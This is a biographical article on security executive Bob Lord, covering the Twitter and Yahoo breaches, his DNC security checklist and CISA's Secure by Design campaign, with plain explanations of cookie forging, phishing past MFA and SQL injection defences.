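# Bob Lord: a career in security leadership, from Twitter and Yahoo to Secure by Design

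## Early security work, Twitter and Yahoo, to 2017

Bob Lord is an American security executive who was Twitter's first security hire and ran security at Yahoo when the company disclosed two of the largest data breaches on record. He later led security at the Democratic National Committee, then worked at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, where he argued that software makers owe their customers a safe product. By then he had spent about twenty years running defences himself, and his time at Yahoo had left an unusually detailed public record of how such defences fail.

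A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's systems and data. According to CISA's *Biography* of Lord, his work as Yahoo's CISO included risk management, product security, electronic crime and programs dealing with advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled attackers who remain in a network after breaking in. Some organisations instead have a chief security officer (CSO), who may also oversee physical security. Executives in either role seldom manage the engineers who write the company's products or the people who set its budget, so much of their work is persuasion.

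Most of what went wrong at Twitter and Yahoo involved how a website recognises its users. A careful site runs each password through a hash function, a one-way calculation that turns any text into a random-looking string, and stores only the result. At the next login, the site hashes whatever the user typed and compares the two. In the questions and answers that accompanied its *Notice of Data Breach* (2016), Yahoo told users that nobody can reverse a hash into the original password. That is true, but a thief can hash millions of guesses until one matches. How well a password resists this depends on the hash function. MD5, an old one, is very fast, so a thief can test guesses quickly. Bcrypt is deliberately slow because it repeats the calculation many times. It also adds a "salt", a random value that differs for each user, so the thief has to attack every password separately.

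After accepting the password, the site sends the browser a session cookie (or session token), a small piece of data that the browser includes with each later request so the user does not have to log in again for every page. The site treats anyone who presents a valid cookie as the user. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof at login, such as a security key or a code on a phone, so a stolen password is no longer enough to log in. But MFA normally protects only the login, not the cookie issued afterwards.

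### Before Twitter

Lord's early work was on encryption in web browsers. Mozilla's *History of NSS* lists him as the manager of Network Security Services (NSS), code that grew out of the support for SSL in Netscape Navigator, the leading browser of the mid-1990s. SSL was the first widely used way of encrypting a connection to a website. Lord also managed the browser component that set up those connections and handled certificates, according to Mozilla's *Personal Security Manager (PSM)*. He was still the manager when Netscape's engineers moved the NSS code onto the open-source Mozilla project's public servers, a step they set out in Mozilla's *Network Security Services (NSS) 3.0 Plan*.

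Another Bob Lord was an executive at AOL and IBM, and a Robert Lord co-founded a health-data company. It seems safe to identify the Netscape manager as the security executive. *Bob Lord on Hacklore, Secure By Design, and Why Incentives Matter*, a podcast note from 1Password, credits him with early cryptographic work there. Threatpost (2015) and SecurityWeek, reporting his move to Yahoo, both list Netscape, AOL and the Linux company Red Hat among his former employers. AOL bought Netscape in 1999, so the AOL listing may only reflect that acquisition.

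### Twitter

Lord was Twitter's first security hire and its director of information security. He built the teams for application security, product security and information security, according to *Tom Perez Announces New Chief Security Officer* (2018), the Democratic National Committee's announcement of his next job after Yahoo. Threatpost credits him with setting up the security and compliance operation and introducing two-factor login, the most common form of MFA. He also added ways to recover an account through a separate channel.

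In *Keeping our users secure*, a Twitter blog post of 1 February 2013, Lord announced that staff had noticed unusual patterns of access that week, found one attack in progress and shut it down moments later. The attackers might already have reached the usernames, email addresses, session tokens and salted passwords of about 250,000 users. Twitter had more than 200 million active users at the time (Collins, 2013, *Twitter says hackers compromise 250K accounts*), so the attack may have affected about one in 800. Lord's team reset the passwords and revoked the session tokens, which could otherwise have let an attacker into an account without a password.

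He told all users to choose passwords of at least ten characters, mixing letters, numbers and symbols, and never to reuse a password across sites. He also repeated the government's advice to disable Java, a programming platform, in their browsers, and mentioned recent break-ins at the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. *Twitter Confirms Compromise of Approximately 250,000 Users* (2013), from the security site DShield, called these references distractions unrelated to the incident and pointed readers to what it considered the important sentence, which listed what the attackers might have taken. The complaint has some merit. Lord wrote that the attackers were not amateurs and had probably hit other companies too, but he did not say whether Java had anything to do with how they got in. But he disclosed the attack within days, much faster than Yahoo disclosed its own breaches, and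 while his team was still investigating. He said he did so because others needed to be warned.

In the spring of 2015 Lord moved to the security company Rapid7 as "CISO in residence", advising its customers on threats, training and policy. He liked it there. In *Bob Lord*, a September 2017 interview in The Parallax, he said he had not wanted another CISO job and had interviewed at Yahoo out of curiosity and because he admired its security team, known inside the company as the Paranoids.

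### Three incidents at Yahoo

Lord succeeded Alex Stamos, who had left for Facebook in June 2015. The table lists the dates of the Yahoo thefts separately from the dates they were announced, two or three years later, because accounts of the breaches often confuse the two. The dates come mostly from Yahoo's annual report, *Form 10-K*, filed on 1 March 2017, and from the U.S. Attorney's Office's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo*, published the same month.

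| Date | Event | Lord's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2013 | An unidentified intruder steals data on Yahoo accounts | Not yet at Yahoo |
| November–December 2014 | A hacker working for Russian intelligence officers, prosecutors allege, copies data on at least 500 million accounts | Not yet at Yahoo |
| 2015 and 2016 | Intruders use or take forged cookies for about 32 million accounts | Joins during this period |
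| 9 November 2015 | Lord starts work | CISO |
| 23 July 2016 | Verizon agrees to buy Yahoo's operating business | CISO |
| September 2016 | The intruders lose their access to the network | CISO |
| 22 September 2016 | Yahoo discloses the 2014 theft | CISO |
| 14 December 2016 | Yahoo discloses the 2013 theft, at more than one billion accounts | CISO |
| March 2017 | Yahoo publishes its board's findings; prosecutors announce charges against four men | CISO |
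| June 2017 | Verizon completes the purchase | CISO |
| 12 September 2017 | Lord leaves | – |
| 3 October 2017 | Yahoo's new owner raises the 2013 figure to all 3 billion accounts | Gone three weeks |

The two thefts yielded much the same kinds of data: names, email addresses, telephone numbers, dates of birth, hashed passwords and, for some users, security questions and answers, some of them unencrypted. Neither thief got payment card or bank details, which Yahoo kept elsewhere. Yahoo had hashed the vast majority of the passwords stolen in 2014 with bcrypt, but those stolen in 2013, in the larger theft, were protected only by the weaker MD5. Yahoo explained that it had begun moving to bcrypt in the summer of 2013, around the time of that theft.

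The forged cookies were a separate problem and in some ways a worse one, since they gave access to the mailboxes themselves. The U.S. Attorney's Office set out how prosecutors believe the 2014 intruders made them:

1. Alexsey Belan, a Latvian-born hacker, got into Yahoo's network and copied at least part of its User Database. Besides names and telephone numbers, this held certain information that goes into making each account's cookies.
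2. He also took the source code with which Yahoo "minted" its cookies, in effect the recipe.
3. With the database and Yahoo's Account Management Tool, which staff used to make and log changes to accounts, the group looked up the people whose mail they wanted to read.
4. They ran the minting code on a chosen account's data, and out came a cookie that Yahoo's servers would accept as their own.
5. They presented that cookie from a browser. The servers treated the browser as one that had already logged in and let it into the account.

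An attacker using a forged cookie never types a password, so neither a strong password nor MFA that the site requires only at login protects the account. The company can block the attack by rejecting the forged cookies, as Yahoo did once its investigators had identified them.

Yahoo counted 32 million accounts for which intruders had used or taken forged cookies. It sent one notice to people whose accounts an intruder might have entered and another to people whose cookie someone had created and taken but, as far as Yahoo could tell, not used. Prosecutors said the conspirators used forged cookies to enter at least 6,500 accounts. They also alleged that Belan got into more than 30 million accounts to harvest contacts for a spam campaign. That figure is close to Yahoo's 32 million, which suggests that most of the cookies were made for spam rather than espionage, though this is an inference.

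### Tracing the intruders

On 1 August 2016, the news site Motherboard reported that a criminal known as Peace was selling the data of about 200 million Yahoo users, according to Fortune's *Yahoo Confirms At Least 500 Million Accounts Were Hacked* (2016). Six days after the September disclosure, Lord told a San Francisco conference that Yahoo had never been able to substantiate the claim, but that investigating it had led the company to the 2014 theft (Roberts, *Yahoo Security Head Discusses Worst Hack in History*, 2016).

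Lord gave a fuller account in May 2017, reported in Fox Business' *Inside Yahoo's Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Security Year*. Yahoo already had a group specialising in hunting APT attackers, and it brought in outside forensic experts to reconstruct events going back years. He described the stages that any such intruder must go through, each of which can leave traces if someone has kept the records. The intruder first does reconnaissance to see which servers exist, then gains a foothold on one of them, then looks for higher privileges, and then moves from machine to machine, because the first is almost never the target.

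Yahoo had not kept enough logs from the time of the 2013 theft. It learned of the theft only because law enforcement handed over files in November 2016 that a third party claimed were Yahoo user data, and the outside experts concluded that they were. International Business Times reported that Lord told the same May audience that Yahoo might never learn how the thief got in, and that he blamed the shortage of logs. He argued that if an intrusion goes unnoticed for six months on average, a company should keep its logs for at least twice that long. By the end of 2016 Yahoo had sent users about 1.5 billion emails, and Lord signed the December notices.

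Yahoo had also underestimated the size of the 2013 theft. On 3 October 2017 it raised its estimate from one billion accounts to 3 billion, which was every account it had, as Hackett reported in *Yahoo Raises Breach Estimate to Full 3 Billion Accounts* (2017). Verizon attributed the change to "new intelligence", according to DW's *All 3 billion Yahoo users affected by 2013 hack* (2017). Yahoo's earlier statement of "more than" one billion was literally correct, but the investigation during Lord's tenure had still missed two thirds of the accounts.

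Investigators got much further on the 2014 theft. In March 2017 US prosecutors announced an indictment of four men. Two of them, Dmitry Dokuchaev and Igor Sushchin, were officers of the FSB, Russia's security service. The prosecutors alleged that these officers had directed and paid Belan and Karim Baratov, a young Canadian. Belan was already the subject of two US indictments and an Interpol notice. Police in a European country had arrested him in 2013, but he escaped to Russia, where, according to the prosecutors, the FSB officers put him to work instead of detaining him. Their targets included Russian journalists, US and Russian officials, and employees of banks and an airline. Belan meanwhile searched mailboxes for gift card numbers and diverted some of Yahoo's search traffic to earn commissions.

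The indictment supports Yahoo's early statement, which some had doubted, that a state-sponsored actor (an attacker who works for or is directed by a government) was responsible, but an indictment is only an accusation. Baratov pleaded guilty in November 2017, but he had broken into accounts at other email providers, so his plea did not test the allegations about Yahoo's own network. The U.S. Attorney's Office called Yahoo's cooperation exemplary. Lord, who went to court in August 2017 to watch Baratov initially plead not guilty, told The Parallax that he wondered how Baratov's life might have gone if someone had given him a proper technology job.

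### The sale, the criticism and the inquiry

Yahoo disclosed the breaches while it was selling its operating business to Verizon, which had agreed in July 2016 to pay about $4.83 billion. Verizon learned of the 2014 theft no more than two days before the public did. In February 2017 the companies cut the price by $350 million, about 7%, and agreed to split certain later costs of the breaches equally. In return, Verizon gave up the right to withdraw from the deal because of the breaches. Yahoo had no insurance for this kind of loss and by then faced about 43 consumer class actions. Lord said in May that buyers in Verizon's position want to know whether the company has found the root cause and whether the attackers are out of the network. His team had to answer those questions.

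Critics, including members of Congress, focused on why Yahoo had taken so long to warn people. The *New York Times*, citing unnamed employees, reported that the chief executive, Marissa Mayer, had underfunded the security team and rejected calls to tell users with compromised accounts to change their passwords. Lord replied in September 2016 that he "didn't understand" the claim about passwords, and in May 2017 that the claim about resources did not fit the culture he knew. His replies described Yahoo from November 2015 onwards, so they offer little evidence about earlier years.

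In November 2016, Yahoo admitted in a regulatory filing that it had identified a state-sponsored actor in its network in late 2014 (Hackett, 2016, *Yahoo Knew About the Breach in 2014*). A committee of independent directors, with outside lawyers and a forensic expert, investigated who had known what, and Yahoo published the committee's conclusions in its annual report. By December 2014, the security team understood that the attacker had stolen backup copies of the user database. Yahoo's senior executives and lawyers knew that a state-sponsored actor had accessed some accounts. The company consulted law enforcement and warned 26 users.

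Yahoo notified 26 users of a 2014 breach that turned out to affect 500 million accounts. The committee could not establish how clearly the security team's knowledge of the stolen database had reached anyone outside the team. It did not conclude that anyone had deliberately suppressed information, but it found that some senior executives had failed to understand or pursue what the team knew, that the lawyers had enough information to investigate further and did not, and that the board was never adequately informed. Ronald Bell, the general counsel, resigned without severance pay. Mayer lost her 2016 bonus (Fortune, 2017) and offered to forgo her 2017 share award. In April 2018 Yahoo's corporate successor agreed to pay a $35 million penalty to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC (2018) found that Yahoo's security team had reported the theft of what it called the "crown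 jewels" within days, but that the company kept telling investors for two years that breaches were only a risk. The company neither admitted nor denied the findings.

When the Democratic National Committee hired Lord, it stated that both breaches occurred before his employment at Yahoo. The dates support this, and he also had no connection to Yahoo during the failures of late 2014. However, the intruders kept their access until September 2016, ten months into his tenure, and forged cookies in both 2015 and 2016. Yahoo's board committee found that the security team, which Lord led from November 2015, knew at the time of cookie-forging incidents by the same attacker in both years. The committee did not publish when he learned of those incidents, or when he learned what his staff had known about the database since 2014. It attached no blame to him, and the only executives it named or identified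 by office were Mayer and Bell. Lord says that his people came across the breach, he "rang the bell" and everyone from Mayer down moved fast. That may well be right about the summer of 2016, but it does not explain what happened in the months before.

### What he told the board

Lord said that the breaches had no bearing on his departure. Verizon was merging Yahoo with AOL, and he wanted to think about how to advise boards and chief executives. He already had a message for them from his time at Twitter, where he said he had learned some things the hard way. In his first presentations to Yahoo's directors, he had used a slide to tell them that the company faced "dedicated human adversaries" who organise their work in campaigns.

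He explained the phrase to The Parallax word by word. "Dedicated" means that attacking is somebody's job, whether they wear a uniform or flip-flops. "Human" means that the attackers decide how to respond each time the defenders improve something. A campaign goes on for a long time, and an attack on one company may be a small part of it. Directors nodded at all this, he said, but most boards and security teams don't act as if they believe it, and buy tools instead. If tools were enough, the hundreds of vendors at the industry's annual trade fair would have solved the problem years ago.

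Lord focused on the attacker's sequence of steps rather than on tools. When his team wanted a change that would annoy developers, they used a diagram of how an intruder moves through a network to show which step the change would make harder. He thought the method was working once employees began to argue back in the same terms. He also tracked measures of risk over time and said that many were improving, though the evidence for that is his word. He credited Stamos with much of what he had to work with, including the full-time "red team", employees who attack their own company using real attackers' methods. Lord said the red team always wins.

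The 2014 failure fits his argument, since according to the committee the security team had understood the theft but the people above it had not. Lord compared a CISO to a personal trainer, who can design the exercises but cannot do them for the client. He wanted directors to stop asking "Are we safe?", because no honest CISO can answer yes, and to ask what else was wrong. When the CISO ran out of answers, he wanted them to hire an outsider to look for more problems.

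## Security chief of the Democratic National Committee, 2018 to 2021

Four months after leaving Yahoo, Lord joined the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the national body of the US Democratic Party. Russian hackers had broken into both organisations. Two groups working for the Russian government entered the DNC's network separately before the 2016 presidential election. Schneier's *Russians Hacking DNC Computers* quotes the security company CrowdStrike, which found that one group had been reading email and chat since the summer of 2015. The other arrived in late April 2016 and went after the party's research on its opponents. According to The New York Times' *The Perfect Weapon*, the hackers were in the network for nearly seven months before the DNC's top officials learned of the attack.

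In March 2016 Russian hackers also got into the personal Gmail account of John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. They used phishing, which means tricking people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. WikiLeaks published emails from both the DNC and Podesta during the campaign, and the party's chairwoman resigned. In July 2018 special counsel Robert Mueller charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers over the DNC breach, the Miami Herald reported.

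On 25 January 2018, DNC chairman Tom Perez announced Lord's appointment as chief security officer, a new post that Axios (2018) described as a response to the hack. In the announcement, Lord said that he and his team would work with the state parties as well as the DNC itself to "change the economics for the attackers".

### Advising without command

Gray said in *Risky Business feature interview* that the DNC had about 200 core staff. Lord said the whole committee was about the size of the security team he had left. Its technology team had grown from nine people in 2016 to more than 30 by August 2018, but Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer, called that "clearly not enough" to serve the entire party (MPR News' *Here's what keeps the Democratic Party's technology boss awake at night* (2018)). Money was also short. Bloomberg reported that the committee had $10.3 million in cash and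 more than $7.3 million in debts and obligations at the end of September 2018.

Most of the people Lord had to protect did not work for the DNC. State parties are largely independent, and each campaign hires its own staff, many of whom use their own phones and laptops and leave after election day. "I don't have the ability to order people to do things," he told CyberScoop in a March 2019 interview, *To prepare for 2020, DNC security chief tries to make hackers' lives*. He also could not manage all their systems, but he could offer advice and use his contacts. Before the 2018 midterm elections, for instance, the DNC invited social media executives to explain how to secure accounts and recognise influence operations.

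### Less software, stronger logins

Lord started by removing old software from the DNC's networks and cancelling contracts with vendors it did not need, and he spent the savings on security, according to The New York Times' *The D.N.C. Didn't Get Hacked in 2020. Here's Why* (2021). The newspaper compared him to Marie Kondo, the Japanese tidying expert. An attacker might exploit any program on a network, so somebody has to keep each one up to date, and Lord's team was too small to do that for software nobody used.

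He then concentrated on logins. In a March 2022 podcast, quoted in Nextgov's *CISA's Newest Advisor Could Soon Have Agencies Asking* (2022), he said that everyone gets conned eventually, and that people who think they are too smart for it are perfect marks. A system therefore has to keep people safe even after they fall for a trick. He thought only security keys that follow the FIDO standard did this, and "decided to move everybody" to them. He also made a point of not shaming employees who reported clicking on a bad link, since shame would discourage future reports.

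The DNC's tests support his view of human judgement. Its technology team had been sending staff simulated phishing emails since September 2017, before he arrived. Duo's *DNC Security Checklist a Good First Step for Defense* reported that by the following summer nearly 80 percent of staff either did not click or asked about the link first. On a staff of 200, that would still leave about 40 people who clicked without asking. The Hill's *Revamping cyber at the DNC* reported that in 2016 the Russians had sent about 30 phishing emails and needed only one click. Even asking did not protect Podesta. When his aide asked about the email, a colleague replied that it was "legitimate", and later said that he had meant to type "illegitimate".

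### The checklist

Lord could not advise every volunteer in the country in person, so his team put its advice into a checklist. He recalled in DeleteMe's *Why Most Cybersecurity Advice Is Wrong* that he treated the text like software, going through it with users one at a time, noting where they got stuck and rewriting it. Many did not know the term MFA, or did not realise that "2FA" and "two-step verification" meant much the same thing. He also asked state offices and campaigns to send in suspicious emails, and used them to improve the checklist.

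He wanted teams to print the list, complete it together and give it to every new recruit, because one careless colleague could put the whole group at risk. The table combines the DNC's *Information Security Checklist* of 19 June 2018 with additions from the version of 22 February 2019, as reported in CyberScoop's *DNC updates cybersecurity advice to protect candidates from hackers in 2020* and by The Washington Times (2019). Later editions were titled *Device and Account Security Checklist*.

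| Instruction | Version | Attack it hinders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Install every system and app update, and check by hand each month | 2018 | Break-ins through flaws the maker has already fixed |
| Encrypt the laptop's drive, with a passphrase of more than 12 characters | 2018 | A thief reading the files on a lost or stolen laptop |
| Set a phone unlock code of at least six characters | 2018 | Someone who finds the phone guessing the code |
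| Use passwords of more than 15 characters | 2018 | Guessing passwords from stolen hashes, a risk after the Yahoo thefts |
| Never reuse a password | 2018 | Trying a password stolen from one site on all the others |
| Keep all passwords in a password manager | 2018 | Both of the above, since nobody can remember dozens of long passwords |
| Turn on two-factor login for email, social media and banking | 2018 | Logging in with a stolen or guessed password |
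| Ask family members to do the same | 2018 | Reaching a well-protected worker through a relative |
| Join Google's Advanced Protection, which requires a physical key | 2019 | Phishing for login codes as well as passwords |
| Avoid login codes sent by text message | 2019 | Intercepting the text |
| Install HTTPS Everywhere, a browser add-on | 2019 | Eavesdropping on unencrypted web traffic |
| Use Signal or Wickr for messages | 2019 | Reading messages on their way or on a company's servers |
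| Use Google's or Microsoft's email service | 2019 | Breaking into a mail server that a small campaign runs badly |
| Prefer a Chromebook or iPad | 2019 | Running malware, which these devices make harder |
| Give no real facts in answer to security questions | 2019 | Resetting a password with answers found online |
| Review privacy settings on social media | 2019 | Collecting personal details to make a scam convincing |

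SecureWorld (2019) objected that the list was consumer-level advice and did not address the techniques Russia had used against the DNC. Duo doubted that the measures would stop an attacker set on one particular target, but thought they would make the attacker work harder. Lord largely agreed that the advice was basic, telling The Hill that the list seemed "so primitive." He compared it to eating right and exercising, and treated firewalls and virtual private networks as secondary.

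I think the objection is weaker than it looks.

The 2016 attackers relied on ordinary phishing. Duo reported that they targeted personal Gmail accounts because the DNC had already turned on two-factor login, a basic security measure, for its staff accounts.

### One email, with and without a key

Suppose a campaign volunteer gets an email that looks like a warning from Google, much like the one Podesta received. It says that someone has her password and that she must change it at once. Its link leads to a copy of Google's login page at a slightly different web address.

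If her account has only a password, she types it in and the attacker has the account. If she also uses codes from a text message or an app, the attacker needs one more step. His page passes her password to the real Google site within seconds, and the real site asks for a code. His page then asks her for the code and, when she types it in, passes that on too. Google sends the session cookie to his browser, and he can read her mail.

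With a security key, the attacker still gets the volunteer's password. But when she registered the key, it created a secret tied to Google's real web address. At each login, her browser sends the key the address she is actually visiting, and the key uses the secret for that address to sign a one-time challenge from the site. The key has no secret for the fake address, so it produces nothing that Google would accept, even if she doesn't notice anything wrong.

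If her account still accepts text messages as a fallback, the attacker can get around the key by asking for one of those instead. This is why the DNC's *Security Checklist* (2025) advises people to switch off the weaker methods once they have a key. A key also doesn't stop malware that steals the session cookie after login, or forged cookies like those used at Yahoo.

The DNC's advice moved towards security keys. In June 2018 the committee told people that any two-factor login would stop the most common phishing attacks. By February 2019 it was telling them to consider Advanced Protection "mandatory", and by 2025 it ranked security keys second only to passkeys, which apply the same idea using a phone or laptop.

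### A false alarm and three warnings

In the early hours of 21 August 2018, the security firm Lookout and the hosting company DigitalOcean told Lord about a website that imitated the login page of VoteBuilder, the party's voter database. Thousands of officials and volunteers had logins. Whoever built the site had paid for the servers with gift cards, which hid their identity. DigitalOcean suspended the account, and the DNC called in federal law enforcement and told the press. In a statement carried in WHYY's *DNC reports attempted cyberattack to feds, says no compromise of voter database*, Lord said it was clear that "the actors were going after the party's most sensitive information".

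By Thursday he had corrected himself. "This was an unauthorized test, not an attack," he told Barrow (2018) in *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test*. The Michigan Democratic Party had arranged the test without telling the DNC. Barrow reported that a technology company built the page, but Bloomberg later attributed it to volunteers from DigiDems, a group that trains digital campaign workers.

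Lord admitted that "we could do a better job" but took the episode as proof that the DNC now had good connections in the security industry. Both points seem fair. The outside firms found the page before anyone had used it to collect passwords, and the response would have been right for a real attack. But nobody in Michigan had told the DNC about the test, and the DNC announced an attack before checking with its state parties. Lord then required state parties to notify the DNC before running such tests, according to Vice's *The DNC False Alarm Hack Is Good Cybersecurity, Bad PR*.

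The evidence behind his warnings to campaigns varied. On 3 August 2018 he emailed state parties, telling them not to buy or use phones from the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei, even cheap or free ones. He cited testimony by the heads of the FBI, CIA and NSA in the email, which appears in full in CyberScoop's *DNC tells candidates not to use Huawei or ZTE devices*. Both companies denied posing a risk.

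On 17 July 2019 Lord told presidential campaigns to delete FaceApp, a popular app for altering photographs, because "FaceApp was developed by Russians". He conceded in the same alert that the privacy risks were unclear, and the company said it did not transfer user data to Russia (CBS News' *DNC Warns 2020 Campaigns Not To Use FaceApp 'Developed By Russians'* (2019)). As Lord argued, a campaign loses almost nothing by avoiding a novelty app. But the alert described no actual attack, and Lord later campaigned against security advice that had the same fault.

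The warning of 26 February 2020 came after someone posing as a member of Bernie Sanders's staff tried to arrange conversations with at least two other campaigns, using a web domain registered in Russia. *Online 'impersonator' tried to contact campaigns, DNC says* (Weissert, 2020) reported that Lord told campaigns to do all business from their official domains and warned that an impersonator might record a call to publish it. He declined to blame Russia, since anyone can register a domain in any country.

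### Results

In early 2019 Lord was confident in basic security measures but unsure how widely they had been adopted. The midterms had passed without a big breach of Democratic data, although state-backed hackers had probed candidates' networks. He wanted to "supersize" whatever had worked. He knew of some well-protected offices but was still looking for a way to find the ones that lagged behind.

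He had also begun to think that he was asking too much of users. He told The Hill that one person who has skipped an update is enough for a breach, and that a large group of people using personal devices will never all be careful. He wanted technology companies to "completely invert the models" and sell products that were safe from the start. At a conference that March, he planned to press Apple, Google and Microsoft for automatic updates.

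The main evidence for his programme is that nothing like the 2016 hack happened again. The DNC was free of hacks in both the 2018 and 2020 elections, according to Matishak, in *CISA names former DNC official as a senior advisor*. That means only that no hack has been reported, and Yahoo's intruders had gone unreported for years. A larger problem is that the Russians may not have tried very hard. Greenberg (2021), in *Foreign Meddling Flooded the 2020 Election*, reported that US intelligence agencies found plenty of disinformation in 2020 but no outright efforts to hack campaigns like those of 2016. Strong defences might have deterred attackers, or Moscow might have changed its plans. Other people had also improved the defences. The DNC had moved data to Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, and the Biden campaign hired its own security staff, as Security Magazine reported.

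There is better evidence that Lord changed the habits of DNC staff. He spoke at every all-hands meeting, and a cartoon of him, the "Bobmoji", hung in the toilets to remind people of the checklist. Employees told The New York Times that when the DNC emailed staff to ask for their T-shirt sizes and addresses so it could send them free gifts, nobody replied. Christopher Krebs, then a senior cybersecurity official in the Trump administration, singled Lord out for praise in 2018.

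There is less evidence from outside the DNC. The Kentucky Democratic Party's *Security Checklist* page urged campaign workers to complete the list and share it with three others, and the Michigan Democratic Party (2023) was still recommending it two years after he left. These pages show that state parties passed the advice on, but not how many people followed it.

Lord left the DNC in 2021. He told his staff on 28 May that he was leaving, The New York Times reported. The paper gave no last day but said the timing would let a successor prepare for the 2022 midterms. The same article dates his arrival to January 2017, which is a year too early because he was still at Yahoo then. CISA announced his next post on 25 April 2022, almost eleven months after he gave notice.

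## Secure by Design at CISA, 2022 to 2025

In April 2022 Lord joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, as a senior technical advisor. CISA helps federal agencies and the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure defend themselves, but it cannot order software companies to change their products. When CISA announced his appointment, Lord said he wanted to "make basic cyber practices accessible to all Americans", which sounded much like his work at the DNC. Within a year he was approaching the problem through software companies, asking them for products that users could keep secure with less effort.

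The Secure by Design campaign began in 2023. On 27 February CISA's director, Jen Easterly, gave a speech titled *Unsafe at Any CPU Speed* (2023) at Carnegie Mellon University. The title was adapted from Ralph Nader's 1965 book on dangerous cars. On 13 April CISA and nine other agencies from seven countries published a white paper, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023).

Lord soon headed the initiative, according to CyberScoop's *Multiple top CISA officials behind 'Secure by Design' resign*. He called the work "never a solo effort" and shared it with Jack Cable, another senior technical advisor, and Lauren Zabierek, a senior advisor who joined in 2023 and had run the cybersecurity project at Harvard's Belfer Center. Lord and Cable presented the plan at the Black Hat security conference that year, comparing software companies with the car makers who had resisted spending on safety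 (TechTarget, 2023). The white paper has no named authors, so outsiders can't tell which of its ideas were Lord's.

### Who should carry the burden

CISA uses the term "software manufacturer" to invite comparison with companies that make physical goods. The agencies define a product as secure by design if its manufacturer built it to protect reasonably against attackers. It is secure by default if that protection works from the first day, with little or no setup and at no extra charge, as seat belts do in a new car.

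The agencies gave manufacturers three principles:

1. Take ownership of customers' security outcomes. A manufacturer should measure what happens to its customers, as well as how much effort it puts into security.
2. Embrace "radical transparency and accountability". It should publish, for example, how many customers use MFA and what caused each flaw in its products.
3. Lead from the top. Senior executives should run the effort themselves, because they decide what the company spends and when it ships.

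The third principle addresses the kind of failure that Yahoo's board committee had found among the company's executives. In the October 2023 revision of *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, the agencies objected to the phrase "executive buy-in" because it implies that somebody had to sell the idea.

The argument for moving responsibility for security from customers to manufacturers is that manufacturers can fix problems with less effort. Many products come with a "hardening guide", a list of settings that the customer must change to make the product safe. Every customer has to find, understand and apply the guide, and a small organisation may have nobody who can. The manufacturer could choose the safe settings once for everybody. The agencies wanted products to arrive locked down, with a "loosening guide" that explained the risk of relaxing each setting.

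They applied the same reasoning to patches, which customers install at their own expense, and to security features that cost extra. Some companies charge more for single sign-on, which lets staff use one well-protected login for many products. Others charge for the logs that investigators need after a break-in, and Lord had seen an investigation at Yahoo carried out without them.

The revision ran to 36 pages, up from 14, after comments from hundreds of people and organisations, according to *Secure by Design*, Wheeler's (2023) summary for the Open Source Security Foundation. Some of the changes made it stricter. The agencies described security in April as "closer to the standard every customer should expect" and by October as a right.

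The October version softened the April paper's position on memory safety. Memory errors let a program read or write outside the space set aside for it. Languages such as Rust and Java prevent most of these errors, while C and C++ do not. The April paper said that partial protections for older code were not enough to count as secure by design. The October version said that they might help in the shorter term, and acknowledged that small manufacturers might struggle with many of the paper's suggestions. Wheeler added that some of the suggestions may be impractical for open-source developers, whose users often pay them nothing.

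### Removing a whole class of defect

The blog post *Categorically Unsafe Software*, by Lord, Cable and Zabierek, gives the clearest account of what manufacturers should do. It relies on two public catalogues. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers each flaw found in a particular product, and CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) numbers the types of error behind those flaws. For example, a flaw in one company's login page gets its own CVE entry. If the cause was SQL injection, a complete entry also carries CWE-89, the label for all flaws of that type.

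SQL is a language in which programs send commands to a database. An SQL injection can work like this:

1. A developer writes a command that means "find the user whose name is '…'" and has the program paste whatever a visitor types between the quotation marks.
2. An ordinary visitor types `anna`, and the database looks up Anna.
3. An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1`. The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command.
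4. The command now means "find every user whose name is x, or for whom 1 equals 1". Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every user.

A parameterised query prevents this because the program sends the command first, with a placeholder for the name, and supplies the name only after the database has interpreted the command. The database then looks for somebody literally called `x' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody.

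If the developer patches only the login form, an attacker can try the search box, which may have the same fault. Filtering out suspicious characters is little better. CISA and the FBI called such filters brittle in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) and said attackers can frequently get around them. A company that requires parameterised queries everywhere, and automatically rejects code without them, no longer has to find each faulty form. The placeholders in these queries can stand only for values, so if users can choose part of the command itself, such as which column to sort by, the developer also needs a fixed list of permitted choices.

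Dark Reading's *CISA Seeks to Curtail 'Unforgivable' SQL Injection Defects* (2024) reported that CISA and the FBI issued that alert because of attacks on MOVEit, a file-transfer product made by Progress Software. The criminal group Cl0p had used an SQL injection flaw to steal customers' data. Progress patched three critical vulnerabilities between 31 May and 15 June 2023. The security company Emsisoft counted 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people affected, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). MySQL, a popular database, had offered the remedy for SQL injection since 2004.

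Lord and colleagues generalised from cases like this, arguing that a company should group its flaws by type, see which types recur, and ask why its developers keep making the same mistake. If many developers make it, the cause probably lies in the tools the company gave them, so more training might not be the best remedy. The company should change the tools before the product ships so that the mistake becomes hard or impossible to make.

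Not everyone in government, or even at CISA, agreed with Lord about training. The SQL injection alert cited "software developers' inattention to security best practices" as a cause, and CWE (2023), in its list of "stubborn" weaknesses, called for a more focused training effort. The history of SQL injection favours Lord's side, since it still ranked third among the most dangerous weaknesses of 2023 after two decades of published advice to developers.

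### Thirteen unforgivable defects

To show how little had changed, Lord and colleagues went back to *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities* (Christey, 2007), a paper from MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE programme. Christey called a flaw unforgivable if many developers had made the same mistake before, if plenty of published material warned against it, and if at least two of these were true: the flaw was obvious, the attack was simple, and a tester could find it within five minutes. The paper lists 13 examples.

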